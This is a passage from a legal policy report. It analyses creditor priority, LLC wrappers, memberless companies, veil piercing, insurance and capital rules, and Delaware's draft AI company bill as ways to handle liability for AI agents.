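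The protection also covers innocent buyers of stolen tokens. In the official comments' example, a hacker steals a token and sells it to an innocent buyer, who keeps it even against the rightful owner. If the person who took 55 ether from aixbt had sold it to such a buyer, the agent's operators could have sued the thief but not recovered the ether from the buyer. Each Bitcoin transfer technically destroys one record and creates another, so an extra rule prevents the former owner from getting around the protection by claiming a right in the old record.

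Three details matter to an agent's suppliers.

- A promise counts as value only once the supplier has performed it. If an agent prepays for 30 days of computing and a lender claims the payment after ten, the supplier has given value only for the ten days.
- New York defines good faith as honesty in fact. If the buyer is also an agent, a court would presumably look at the honesty of whoever runs it, much as the court in *Quoine* looked at the programmer's knowledge.
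- The buyer takes the token free of claims, but not necessarily every right attached to it. A stablecoin's value depends on the right to redeem it. The comments extend full protection to a right to payment if the issuer has promised to pay whoever controls the token, so the issuer's redemption terms matter.

These rules favour the shop that sold the agent some data over lender A, who had only a notice in a registry. That seems right for small payments, because a seller can't search a registry for a sale worth a tenth of a cent.

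### The slave's fund and the deployer's own claim

The deployer may also claim to be a creditor. Suppose the wallet has $200,000 left after the secured lender is paid, and the agent owes $750,000 to outsiders and $100,000 to the deployer for a loan. The same problem arose in Roman law with the *peculium*, the fund that a slave managed. The comparison applies only to the accounts, since a slave was a human being whom the law treated as property.

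Digital Bytes' *Rome’s 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* proposes a modern *peculium*, the fund a Roman slaveholder let a slave manage, for AI agents. It would have a segregated wallet, spending limits and human approval for borrowing or pledging assets. Arbel and colleagues also expect deployers to want to separate the assets they give an agent, because their trust in it is limited. Digital Bytes relies on the jurist Gaius, who explained that a slaveholder could owe more than the fund held if he had ordered the transaction or appointed the slave to run the business.

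In the same part of his *Institutes*, Gaius described two ways of dividing the fund when the slaveholder's liability was limited. Under the ordinary claim, the slaveholder first deducted whatever the slave owed him, and other creditors could claim only the remainder. Among them, whoever won a judgment first was paid first. But if the slaveholder knew that the slave was using the fund to trade, creditors could demand a proportionate distribution of the trading assets. The slaveholder lost his deduction and ranked equally with the other creditors. He carried out the distribution himself, and a creditor could sue him for cheating.

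| Where the deployer's $100,000 ranks | Deployer receives | Outsiders receive | Outsiders, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, as under the ordinary Roman claim | $100,000 | $100,000 | 13.3 cents |
| Equally, as when the slaveholder knew of the trade | $23,529 | $176,471 | 23.5 cents |
| Last | Nothing | $200,000 | 26.7 cents |

A deployer who sets up an agent to trade always knows about the trade, so even under the Roman rules the deployer would at best rank equally with the other creditors.

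If the agent has no wrapper, the deployer has no claim, because the deployer owns the wallet and people can't owe themselves money. The ranking matters when a company owns the wallet and the deployer has lent the company money. American courts usually rank an owner's genuine loan equally with other unsecured debts, but can move it down if the owner behaved unfairly. They can also treat a supposed loan as an investment if it was never really a loan. German law generally puts shareholders' loans last.

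The German approach suits agents better because the deployer sees the logs first, can take money out before the suppliers notice trouble, and can write the loan agreement alone. The main objection is that a deployer who expects to rank last won't lend an agent the $20,000 it needs to finish a profitable job. Legislators could make an exception for rescue loans that the deployer records publicly before sending the money.

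Article 12 makes a stricter rule for insiders more important. A lender who takes control under an agreement with the borrower doesn't need that agreement in a signed document. So after the company fails, a deployer who already has its key could claim to have had an unwritten security agreement all along. Other creditors would have no filing to check the claim against. A court should want evidence from before the failure, such as messages or accounts that mention the security.

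### Should injured strangers rank higher?

American bankruptcy law generally puts injured people among the ordinary unsecured creditors. Congress has made a few exceptions, including one for people killed or injured by drunk drivers, but even those claims rank behind secured lenders.

Tort creditors are people the agent has harmed. The argument for ranking them higher is that, unlike lenders, they had no chance to bargain over the risk. Priority for lenders can also shift the cost of harm away from the borrower. A deployer who pledges the whole wallet to a lender gets a lower interest rate, partly because the people harmed will bear any damage that the wallet can't cover.

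In the example with two lenders, suppose a stranger has won a judgment for $250,000. Because secured loans rank ahead of tort claims, the stranger gets nothing from the wallet. If tort claims ranked first, the stranger would receive the full $250,000, B would receive $150,000 and A would receive nothing.

Opponents reply that lenders would charge for the extra risk. If B would otherwise lend for a year at 8 per cent but sees a 5 per cent chance that a tort claim will wipe out the loan, it must charge about 13.7 per cent to earn the same on average. Careful deployers would pay the higher rate too if B couldn't distinguish them from careless ones. Some lenders would refuse to lend, and others would use blockchain contracts that repay them automatically before a court can act.

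Part of the extra interest covers a real cost of running a dangerous agent, which strangers now pay. B can also reduce this cost by requiring insurance, or by refusing to lend to an agent with permission to delete other people's files. Ship finance suggests that lenders can adapt. In American maritime law, the victim of a collision ranks ahead of a bank with a mortgage on the ship, yet banks still lend on ships and normally require the owner to insure them. Insurers have centuries of experience with ships and very little with agents, so lenders would find it harder to adapt to agents at first.

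English law reserves part of the assets under a floating charge (security over a changing stock of assets) for unsecured creditors, up to £800,000. A similar reserve, limited to strangers the agent has injured, would be a compromise that leaves lenders a predictable share of the wallet. This seems a better starting point than giving those strangers full priority, because a lender can calculate the reserve before making the loan but can't know how large a future tort claim will be.

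Ranking creditors doesn't help them if the agent's wallet is empty. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers requiring agents with no traceable owner to hold capital. He builds on the economist Steven Shavell's point that liability deters only up to the value of the assets a court can seize. Pearson presents the requirement as a thought experiment and warns that setting it high could push agents out of the regulated system. The ranking rules add another difficulty, because a deployer or an agent could post the capital and then pledge it to a lender who takes control of it. The requirement would protect strangers only if the law barred security interests in the capital and an independent custodian kept it where the agent couldn't spend it.

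## Putting the agent in a company, and when courts look behind it

A deployer can avoid many of these difficulties by forming a company before switching the agent on. The company can own the tokens, make contracts, appear in court and go bankrupt. The ordinary form is a limited liability company (LLC) with one human member, who owns it and lets the agent run the business. In Fortune (2026), Delaware's Secretary of State and a co-author recommend giving AI a legal form because this creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". But a claimant can normally collect only what the company owns, and the deployer decides how much that is.

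### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that an LLC doesn't even need a human member. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2015) describes a way to put software in charge of an LLC under existing law.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement, the private contract that governs how an LLC is run.
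3. The agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software directs.
4. The person withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

Only the company is a legal person, but the software now decides what it buys, sells and signs. The method needs an LLC because a corporation must have human directors. Fagan expects a milder version, in which owners move automated parts of a business into separate entities governed by their charters, by-laws or contracts. Any human manager would then be more like a trustee, who looks after property, than a director, who makes business decisions.

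The main legal dispute is over what happens after the last member leaves. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The Act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and the 90-day rule isn't among them, so Bayern concludes that the agreement can override it.

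One objection is that the Act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so a company without members arguably doesn't have one. But a member made the agreement before leaving, and the Act binds the company itself to it. Delaware's statute is less helpful to Bayern. It lets the agreement change the 90-day period, but that period exists so that the last member's representative can bring in a new member, which suggests the legislators expected one to arrive.

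Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), rejects Bayern's reading of the statutes. Bayern answers this kind of criticism in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), arguing that courts seldom undo a business structure that satisfies the statute, and would struggle to distinguish a company run by software from one whose owner never interferes. The method also has to work in only one state, and it has substitutes. For example, two LLCs could each be the other's only member. Both would then have a member, so the 90-day rule would never apply, but neither would have a human owner.

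Bayern has a respectable argument from the text, but a deployer would be unwise to rely on it without a court decision. If a judge disagrees, the company dissolves and must be wound up. That could help creditors, because under the uniform Act a court can appoint someone to wind up a dissolved company that has no members, and that person could collect the assets and pay the debts.

A memberless company would also have practical problems. It needs a registered agent to receive court papers, and a state can dissolve it for failing to file reports or pay fees. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC*, a guide from a firm that provides banking to AI agents, warns that banks trace ownership through any chain of companies to natural persons. An AI agent that keeps its money in USDC could manage without a bank account, but it would still need to pay the registered agent.

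### Why one state cannot easily stop this

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepts that software can control a company and considers this a serious danger. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) argues that such companies would do best in crime, where having no human controller to arrest is the greatest advantage. A company would also give the software an identity to trade under, so customers might not realise that no human was in charge.

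LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent this. Software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and governments often can't tell who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration quickly and keep its assets and contracts. If Ohio banned companies run by software, a company there could re-register in a state that allows them, and Ohio's courts would generally apply the new state's law to its internal affairs. Ohio would lose the registration fees and change little else. States that compete for those fees therefore have little reason to be strict.

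Later events support part of this argument. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The Delaware officials writing in Fortune agree with LoPucki that prohibition is hard, and think a ban is unlikely to work. They conclude that Delaware, which they see as "positioned to lead", should offer a legal form instead.

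The state laws against AI personhood would not necessarily help either, because a court in Utah can recognise an LLC as the legal person and treat the software as its tool without recognising that the software has any rights.

LoPucki goes too far, however, in treating regulation by any government as virtually impossible. A state can regulate what a company does within its borders, even though it can't control where the company registers. New York can require every taxi on its streets to carry insurance, whichever state chartered the owner. It could also require insurance for agents that handle residents' money or files. Congress could set a national rule, which would leave foreign registration as the main way to avoid regulation.

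### What happened with Manfred

Manfred is an AI agent on ClawBank, a service that forms companies and provides bank accounts for agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that Manfred had formed Aineko LLC in Ohio "without any direct instruction". Its developer, Justice Conder, who also founded Fraction Software, said in a statement quoted by Claw Times that this was the first time, to the company's knowledge, that an agent had started and completed the formation of its own corporation. Manfred filled in the tax authority's Form SS-4, received an employer identification number within seconds, opened an insured bank account and created a crypto wallet.

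Accounts differ on what humans signed. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) reports that no human signed the founding documents. Claw Times says a human had to co-sign the initial filing, and *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents* says this was the human's only part. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says Conder signed as the LLC's guarantor, but gives no source.

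The filing rules make the accounts in which a human signed the paperwork more believable. Ohio requires one or more "persons" to sign an LLC's articles of organization, and software isn't a person. Form SS-4 asks for a responsible party, normally an individual with a taxpayer number who owns or controls the company, and a signature under penalty of perjury. Manfred may well have typed every answer on the form, but a person had to take legal responsibility for them. Conder is the most likely responsible party, although this is an inference.

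Ohio's statute determines who may form a company. Rentier Digital argues that Manfred used a loophole open since *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), because nobody had written that a non-human can't create a corporation. But that case stopped New Hampshire from rewriting a college's charter and didn't settle who may form a company.

A bank account may also have existed before Aineko LLC did. JBizNews reports that Manfred claimed to have one in a manifesto published the month before the announcement. *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account* (Griffin, 2026) dates the article 12 April, almost three weeks before ClawBank's post. If the account did come first, it must have initially belonged to somebody else, and a creditor of the company would want to know whether and when the money in it became the company's.

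Aineko is most likely an ordinary LLC whose paperwork an agent completed, so it isn't evidence that Bayern's memberless company works. A claimant could get the articles from Ohio's Secretary of State, but would probably need discovery to see the operating agreement and learn who the members are.

Other firms have made the same process routine. According to the Miami Herald, Meow lets an agent form a company, open its account and make payments from a typed instruction. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes doing all this for a Delaware LLC in one conversation, with the human owner's identity check as the only step left to a person.

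In June 2026, two agents inside Ohio companies signed a logo design contract on ClawBank. The article on the deal raises the question of who would give evidence if one of them broke the contract. American federal courts already require a company to choose one or more people to testify about what it knows. Those people would first have to study the agent's logs. A company with a human owner can find someone to do this, but a company with no members might not be able to.

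### When a court disregards the company

Veil piercing is a court's decision to hold a company's owners liable for its debts. The tests vary by state, but a claimant usually has to show that the owner and the company were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would allow a fraud or serious injustice. Courts look for too little capital, mixing of the owner's and company's funds, ignored formalities and deception. They treat LLCs in much the same way.

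In a 1991 study of about 1,600 American cases, the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts pierced the veil in roughly 40 per cent of them, and only in companies with few shareholders. Claimants succeeded more often in contract cases than in tort cases, although a larger study by Peter Oh in 2010 found little difference. The figures cover only disputes that reached a published decision, so they don't give the odds for a typical creditor.

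*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) shows how far an owner can divide up a business. A New York taxi hit John Walkovszky. The cab belonged to a company that owned two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 in liability insurance. Carlton held stock in ten such companies, which allegedly shared their finances, supplies, repairs and garages.

New York's highest court rejected Walkovszky's claim against Carlton as first written. If the ten companies were really one business, Walkovszky might collect from all ten, but that would not make Carlton personally liable. For that, Walkovszky had to allege that Carlton was doing business in a personal capacity, for example by moving personal funds in and out of the companies. Carrying only the minimum insurance was not enough, since the legislature had set that minimum and could raise it. Judge Kenneth Keating dissented because he thought the owners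 had deliberately left the companies unable to pay for accidents that were bound to happen. Walkovszky later rewrote the complaint, and the courts allowed the new version to proceed.

Meow's *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* recommends a structure much like Carlton's. If each agent has its own company, a mistake by one doesn't expose the others' money. Suppose a deployer has ten agents, each in an LLC with $20,000, and one agent does $500,000 of damage. The victim can collect $20,000 if a court treats each company as separate, or $200,000 if it treats all ten as one business. The victim could recover the remaining $300,000 only if the court pierced through to the deployer or the victim had another claim against the deployer.

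Meow acknowledges that courts can pierce the veil. Mixing assets between the companies gives a claimant strong evidence but rarely settles the case alone, so Meow overstates the danger when it warns that mixing "collapses the veil".

### When software keeps the books

An agent can change the value of the usual evidence, because it can follow formalities perfectly at almost no cost.

**Thin capital.** A wallet's history shows how much the company had on any date, so a court can compare the balance with the risks of the business. Five thousand dollars may be plenty for an agent that buys weather data but very little for one allowed to alter hospital records. A deployer who tells the agent to send away every dollar above a low limit has chosen to keep the company short of capital. Courts often focus on the capital a company had at the start, so the claimant should find both the opening balance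 and the instruction to remove profits.

**Mixed funds.** A person who pays for groceries from the company's account may just be careless. An agent makes fewer such mistakes and can label every transfer between companies as a loan or a fee, but the labels alone prove little. If ten companies' agents share a wallet, a court should ask whether the accounts show how much of the balance belongs to each company and whether the loans were repaid. If each company has its own wallet but one deployer moves money among them as needed, tidy records may only show that the funds were mixed.

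**Ignored formalities** were already a weak factor for LLCs, since under many statutes courts cannot hold members liable merely because the company neglected them. The factor becomes weaker still if an agent can write minutes for a meeting that nobody held. Records made at the time are better evidence than a complete set produced after the lawsuit began, so a claimant should ask for the original files and their timestamps.

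**Fraud or injustice.** If an agent lies to a supplier about the company's finances, the supplier may have a fraud claim against the company, but that alone doesn't show that the owner has abused the company. The court will ask what the owner told the agent to say, and whether the owner learned of the lies and kept the money. The ruling in *Quoine* about a programmer's knowledge is a sensible comparison, although it concerned mistake in contract law.

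A claimant usually tries to show that the owner dominated the company, and a deployer can answer that the agent made all the decisions. A court shouldn't accept that answer too quickly. It should ask whether the deployer could redirect the agent and take the company's money, even if the deployer seldom needed to interfere.

A memberless company has no owner for a court to hold liable, but some courts look beyond the list of shareholders. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a federal appeals court in New York held that a software developer who owned no shares in a company could count as its "equitable owner" because he controlled it. The claimant still had to prove that the developer used that control to commit a wrong. A person who formally leaves an LLC but keeps a private way to redirect its software could face the same argument.

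### Suing the owner without piercing anything

Even with limited liability, a company's owners are liable for their own wrongs. If Ana negligently drives the bakery's van into a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue both Ana and the bakery.

The same is true of a deployer whose carelessness lets an agent delete a stranger's files. The stranger doesn't have to prove that the company was a sham. For an agent with one owner, this will often be a better claim than veil piercing, because it depends on what the owner did about the danger rather than on how well the company kept its books. It also makes it risky for the deployer to argue that "the agent did everything". That argument may show that the deployer didn't dominate the company, but it may also help to prove that the deployer failed to supervise the agent.

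The claim is weaker against an owner who only invested. Someone who put in $20,000, had no part in configuring the agent and received a share of the profits hasn't personally done anything careless. Anyone the agent harmed may then be able to sue only the company.

Owners also become liable for any debts they personally guarantee. If Conder did guarantee Aineko's debts, Conder's liability would depend on the guarantee's wording. Rentier Digital takes the guarantee to cover torts, but a guarantee given to a bank normally covers only debts to that bank, not claims by tort victims.

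### Getting back money the company gave away

The law on fraudulent transfers, now often called voidable transactions, lets creditors recover property that a debtor moved out of their reach. England has had a statute on this since 1571. Most American states use versions of a uniform act, and bankruptcy law has its own rules.

A transfer can be voidable if the debtor meant to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. Judges usually infer this intent from the circumstances, such as a secret transfer to a relative just before a lawsuit. A transfer can also be voidable, whatever the debtor's intent, if the debtor received too little in return while it was insolvent or had unreasonably small assets for its business.

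The second rule suits agents well. Suppose an LLC's agent sends everything above $20,000 to the deployer each midnight. On Monday afternoon, with $140,000 in the wallet, the agent destroys a stranger's records, causing $250,000 of damage. At midnight it sends the deployer $120,000. The company was already insolvent and got nothing in return, so the stranger should be able to recover the $120,000, even if neither the agent nor the deployer knew about the damage at the time. If $10,000 of it had been fair pay for the deployer's work, the deployer could probably keep that part.

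Payments from earlier months are harder to recover because the company wasn't insolvent then. The stranger would have to show that the company's remaining assets were unreasonably small for such a risky business, or that the deployer had arranged the nightly payments to keep money from future victims. An instruction like "empty the wallet if anyone threatens to sue" would be unusually direct evidence of that intent. Under the uniform act, creditors usually have up to four years to bring these claims, though the details vary.

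The rules also apply to a deployer who moves personal savings into the agent's company to keep them from a bank or a former spouse. In both cases, a court can order a person to return the value, but it has much less power over a recipient it can't identify.

### The judgment-proof problem

These remedies can recover only money that exists. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why a company with too little money to pay for the harm it might cause takes too little care to prevent it.

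Suppose a company's agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing $2 million of harm this year. A $30,000 precaution, such as testing every update on a copy of the customer's system, would cut the chance to 5 per cent. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) would fall from $200,000 to $100,000, so the precaution is worth its cost.

Now suppose the company has only $200,000 at stake. The precaution would cut its expected loss from $20,000 (10 per cent of $200,000) to $10,000 (5 per cent). That saves $10,000 but costs $30,000, so the company skips the precaution. The precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least $600,000 to lose, since 5 per cent of $600,000 is $30,000.

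The company may also take on work that costs society more than it brings in. Suppose the agent's job brings in $50,000 after its other costs, but costs society $130,000 in testing and expected harm even with the precaution. If the company skips the testing, it bears only $20,000 of the expected losses, so it expects to gain $30,000. It also won't want to insure the full $2 million voluntarily, because a fair premium without the precaution would be $200,000, ten times what it expects to lose if uninsured.

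Moving each agent into its own LLC, making nightly payments to the owner and securing loans on the wallet all make this worse by reducing what each company can lose. LoPucki's *The Death of Liability* (1996) describes more generally how businesses can put their valuable assets in one entity and their risky activities in another.

The problem remains even if the agent acts to protect the company's money. Arbel and colleagues argue that damages would deter the AIs running an A-corp by taking resources they need for their goals. But this incentive is limited to the amount the company can lose. In the example, an AI that manages $200,000 and wants to keep as much as possible would skip the testing, as a selfish human owner would.

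### Capital, insurance or the owner's savings

Legislators can make a company keep more money, make it insure its victims, or let the victims claim from its owners.

A minimum capital rule would have to require at least $600,000 in this example. If the owner could earn 4 percentage points more by investing that money elsewhere, the rule would cost $24,000 a year. That may be worth paying for an agent that could do $2 million of damage, but it would be far too much for one that could do only $5,000. Even when the rule works, the victim of a $2 million accident is still $1.4 million short.

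Thieves could also take the capital. Rentier Digital reports that attackers drained $500,000 from a crypto wallet in April 2026 by compromising the software that routed requests between an agent and a payment service. The capital rules in Delaware's draft bill for AI-run companies, discussed with the other proposed forms, have the same problem.

Companies in Europe have avoided such rules by registering in another country. In the *Centros* case (1999), a Danish couple who intended to trade only in Denmark registered their private company in England. Denmark required minimum capital of 200,000 kroner, while England required none. The European Court of Justice ruled that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's branch. This resembles the competition LoPucki predicts among American states.

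Compulsory insurance would do more for victims. If an insurer covers the whole $2 million, the fair premium is $200,000 without testing and $100,000 with it, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. Spending $30,000 on testing then saves the company $100,000 in premiums, provided the insurer can check that the company tests its updates. If the insurer can't check, it charges the same either way, so the company has no reason to spend the $30,000 and may be more careless than if it had no insurance. Shavell reached a similar conclusion in a 2005 comparison of asset requirements and compulsory insurance.

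Insurers can monitor an agent more easily than a taxi. They can require access to its logs, read its spending limits on the blockchain and refuse cover if it can delete files. But a new model can change the risk overnight, and one faulty update could make thousands of agents fail together, which would make losses harder to spread than if accidents happened independently. In January 2026, the analytics firm Verisk introduced standard wording that American insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, so a deployer can't assume that an ordinary business policy covers an agent.

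The taxi company in Walkovszky had the $10,000 of insurance the law required, but that was too little for a serious injury. A legislature that requires agents to carry insurance should set the minimum according to the harm their permissions allow them to cause, and revise it as the agents become more capable.

*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) proposes making shareholders personally liable for a company's torts, but not for its contracts. Each shareholder would owe a part of the unpaid damages proportional to their stake in the company. Suppose three friends each own a third of an LLC that has $200,000, and its agent does $2 million of harm. After the LLC paid its $200,000, each friend would owe $600,000. If one friend couldn't pay, the victim couldn't collect that part from the other two, but could if the three were partners.

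The proposal would protect strangers but not suppliers, who can bargain for a guarantee. It would also make the owners consider more of the harm when deciding how much to spend on precautions.

The table applies the three remedies to the company in the example, and assumes that the owner can't hide any assets.

| Rule | Does the company buy the precaution? | Available to the victim of a $2 million accident |
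|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, $200,000 in the company | No | $200,000 |
| Minimum capital of $700,000 | Yes | $700,000 |
| Full insurance, and the insurer checks the testing | Yes | $2 million |
| Full insurance, but the insurer can't check | No | $2 million |
| Unlimited tort liability, owner has another $900,000 | Yes | $1.1 million |
| Unlimited tort liability, owner has another $100,000 | No | $300,000 |

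Critics of Hansmann and Kraakman concentrated on large companies with traded shares. Joseph Grundfest (1992) argued that investors would find ways around the rule, and that risky shares would end up with people American courts couldn't easily collect from. Janet Cooper Alexander (1992) pointed out that a state court may lack jurisdiction over shareholders who live elsewhere and have done nothing in the state. Other defenders of limited liability argue that it lets people invest in many companies without monitoring each one closely.

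These objections are weaker when the deployer owns all of an agent's company and runs it from a laptop. There is no stock market to disrupt, and the owner is already best placed to choose the precautions. Arbel and colleagues nevertheless defend limited liability for the A-corp, and this report considers their argument with the other new forms. An owner could still try to avoid the rule by putting the company in a penniless friend's name or by leaving it with no members.

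For agents that can do serious harm to strangers, compulsory insurance is the better main rule, because it can pay the victim even if the owner is poor or missing. Unlimited tort liability is a useful addition where the owner has savings, especially if insurers can't observe how carefully the company operates. This liability should extend to anyone who secretly controls the company or takes its profits. Otherwise, deployers will have a reason to use Bayern's fourth step and formally withdraw while keeping both the control and the profits.

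## Judging the legal forms proposed for AI-run entities

Legislators could use a new kind of company to make an agent's owner put up capital or answer for the harm the agent does. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June, would create one, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

An AIC is a legal person that can own property, sue and be sued. It has exactly one owner, called the member, and an AI agent manages it without routine human supervision. It may have any lawful purpose except banking.

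The draft blocks Bayern's method of leaving a company under the control of software. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and its operating agreement can't change that rule. One AIC can't own another, so two can't own each other. But an ordinary LLC can be the member, and the draft doesn't expressly require a human to own that LLC.

Every AIC would operate in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which businesses run supervised tests and officials can exempt them from particular rules. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice, decides who may enter, and applicants can't appeal. The sandbox lasts 30 months, and each test can last up to 24 months.

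Two definitions make the programme narrower than its supporters suggest. The draft's sandbox chapter admits only entities formed in Delaware, so a programmer working alone would have to form a company first and have it own the AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, write that the member can be a person or an entity, and another chapter of the draft does allow a human member.

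Participants may also test their agents only with a "counterparty", which the draft again defines as an entity. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell to a hotel chain but not to a tourist. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) introduces the proposal with Luna and Andon Market, but a gift shop with walk-in customers seemingly would not qualify. The restriction may be a drafting error, since the same chapter includes directions for counterparties on where to take consumer complaints.

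### The five-part capital test

The member must put in enough money at the start, and add more when necessary, to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". The company must pass five tests at the same time.

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is in.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount. Liabilities include contingent ones, which the company will owe only if something happens, such as losing a lawsuit.
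5. Its cash and cash equivalents at least equal the minimum capital amount.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $250,000. An AIC has $400,000 in stablecoins and $50,000 in the bank, and owes $150,000. It passes the fourth test because its $450,000 in assets exceeds the required $400,000. For the fifth test, only the $50,000 in the bank clearly counts, so the company is $200,000 short unless stablecoins also count.

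Stablecoins such as USDC probably don't count as cash or cash equivalents under the draft. It defines cash as money, currency or an unpledged, unrestricted balance in a demand or deposit account. A judge would have to stretch "money" or "currency" to cover a private company's token. The draft defines cash equivalents as "highly liquid marketable securities" with a maturity of three months or less when bought. USDC has no maturity date, and the GENIUS Act excludes permitted issuers' payment stablecoins from the federal definition of a security.

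The company could fix the problem by redeeming $200,000 of its stablecoins for dollars in the bank. That would help creditors, because a court can reach a bank account more easily than a private wallet. The result is still odd, given how the governor presented the sandbox project. Spotlight Delaware reports that when the billionaire Mark Cuban called in April for a state to let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the project. One sentence in the definition of cash would settle whether redeemable stablecoins count as cash.

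After the conversion, the company passes the fourth test by $50,000. A stranger then claims $500,000 for damaged files and has a 20 per cent chance of winning. The company falls $450,000 short if it must count the whole claim, or $50,000 short if it may multiply the claim by its probability of success. The draft doesn't specify which method to use.

The second test sets no dollar amount, and it could be the hardest to pass. In the earlier example of an agent that might do $2 million of harm, the company needed at least $600,000 at stake for testing updates to be worth the cost. A court could decide that $250,000 is not enough capital for such a business, whatever minimum the Secretary of State has set. That would protect victims, but members could not be sure in advance that they had complied.

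### What the company is presumed to know

Claims for fraud or mistake often depend on what somebody knew, which is hard to establish about a language model. The draft presumes that the AIC and its agent know any fact the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

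This would change a case like *Quoine*, where the court looked at the programmer's knowledge. Suppose an AIC sells ether at 250 times the market price to a buyer whose software has failed. Because a capable model can infer that nobody would knowingly pay so much, the law would presume that the AIC knew of the mistake. The buyer would then have a better chance of undoing the sale.

The rule may be too broad, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts if someone asks the right question. If one obscure forum post describes a defect in a product the AIC resells, the company might have to rebut a presumption that it knew about the defect. Its logs could show that the agent never considered the defect, but they could not show that the agent was unable to do so.

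The presumption doesn't extend to the member. An outsider could use it to win a judgment against the company, but would need other evidence of what the member knew. The draft also treats outsiders as knowing everything in the company's public filings, even if they haven't read them.

### When the member has to pay

An AIC's debts are its own, as an LLC's are. The draft also restricts veil piercing. If the company was adequately capitalised when it acted, a claimant can't hold the member liable under agency law or solely because the AIC was the member's instrument. An agent can spend $300,000 in an afternoon, so the claimant may need bank and wallet records from the hour of the act to establish how much capital the company had.

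If a company fails the capital test, the draft only allows the claimant to make the usual arguments about instruments and agency. Those arguments can fail, so the member isn't automatically liable, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe the failure to capitalise as an exception to the shield. A company that could pay all its debts would expose its member to these arguments just by keeping too much in USDC.

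Two exceptions apply no matter how well the member funds the company. The first covers a member who uses the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft counts a violation as wilful if the violator "should have known" that the law prohibited that kind of conduct, which is closer to carelessness than to the ordinary meaning of "wilful". The second covers a member who causes or allows business that they knew, or should have known, was outside the company's statement of purpose. For example, if an AIC set up to translate documents starts trading derivatives, a member who ignores the warnings could owe the losses. Members also stay liable for their own conduct, such as negligent supervision.

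A separate provision could matter more to creditors than any of these. If the AIC falls below the capital standard, the member must contribute whatever is needed to restore it, and a creditor may enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Suppose the AIC with $450,000 of assets and $150,000 of debts causes $2 million of harm. It would then owe $2.15 million and need more than $2.4 million of assets to pass the fourth test. Read literally, the draft requires the member to contribute just over $1.95 million. That would allow the AIC to pay every creditor, but it would leave the member without limited liability.

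The drafters are very unlikely to have meant that, because the draft also provides that a member is not liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" solely for being the member. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield is the incentive to join the sandbox, and compared it to the one any LLC has. A court might therefore limit the duty to restoring the $250,000 minimum, or find that the duty ends once the harm has made the company insolvent.

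The table shows what the AIC's creditors would receive under each reading, ignoring legal costs and assuming that they all rank equally.

| Reading of the duty to contribute | Member has $5 million | Member has $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore full capitalisation | 100 cents per dollar | 25.6 cents |
| Contribute up to $250,000 | 32.6 cents | 25.6 cents |
| Contribute nothing after the harm | 20.9 cents | 20.9 cents |

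TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, found the shield too generous and poorly justified. In *Alternative Entities*, Jenkins (2026) notes that another law professor, Ann Lipton, questions whether it would provide the protection its designers intend. Jenkins also asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

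Baker's worry is better founded if the member is a company with no assets, which the sandbox rules make easy to arrange. Because only entities can apply, a second layer of limited liability will always separate the AIC from the people behind it. An applicant must prove that it is itself adequately capitalised, but the continuing duty to add money protects only the AIC's capital. A member that expects a large claim could also try to transfer the AIC to a poorer company. The draft makes the new member liable for the old one's obligations but leaves open whether the old one remains liable. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring insurance or a guarantee from a solvent owner.

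The draft makes insurance optional. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* suggests the AIC may be an entirely new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance, which pays for claims against the people who run a company. An AIC has no human manager to insure, and even if it had one, its victims would need a policy that covers harm done by the agent.

### Payments to the member and claims at the end

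Either the agent or the member can decide to pay money out to the member if the AIC would still pass all five tests afterwards. For example, an AIC with $250,000 in the bank, $200,000 of USDC and $150,000 of debts can pay out slightly less than $50,000. It must pay in USDC because it needs all its cash to meet the minimum.

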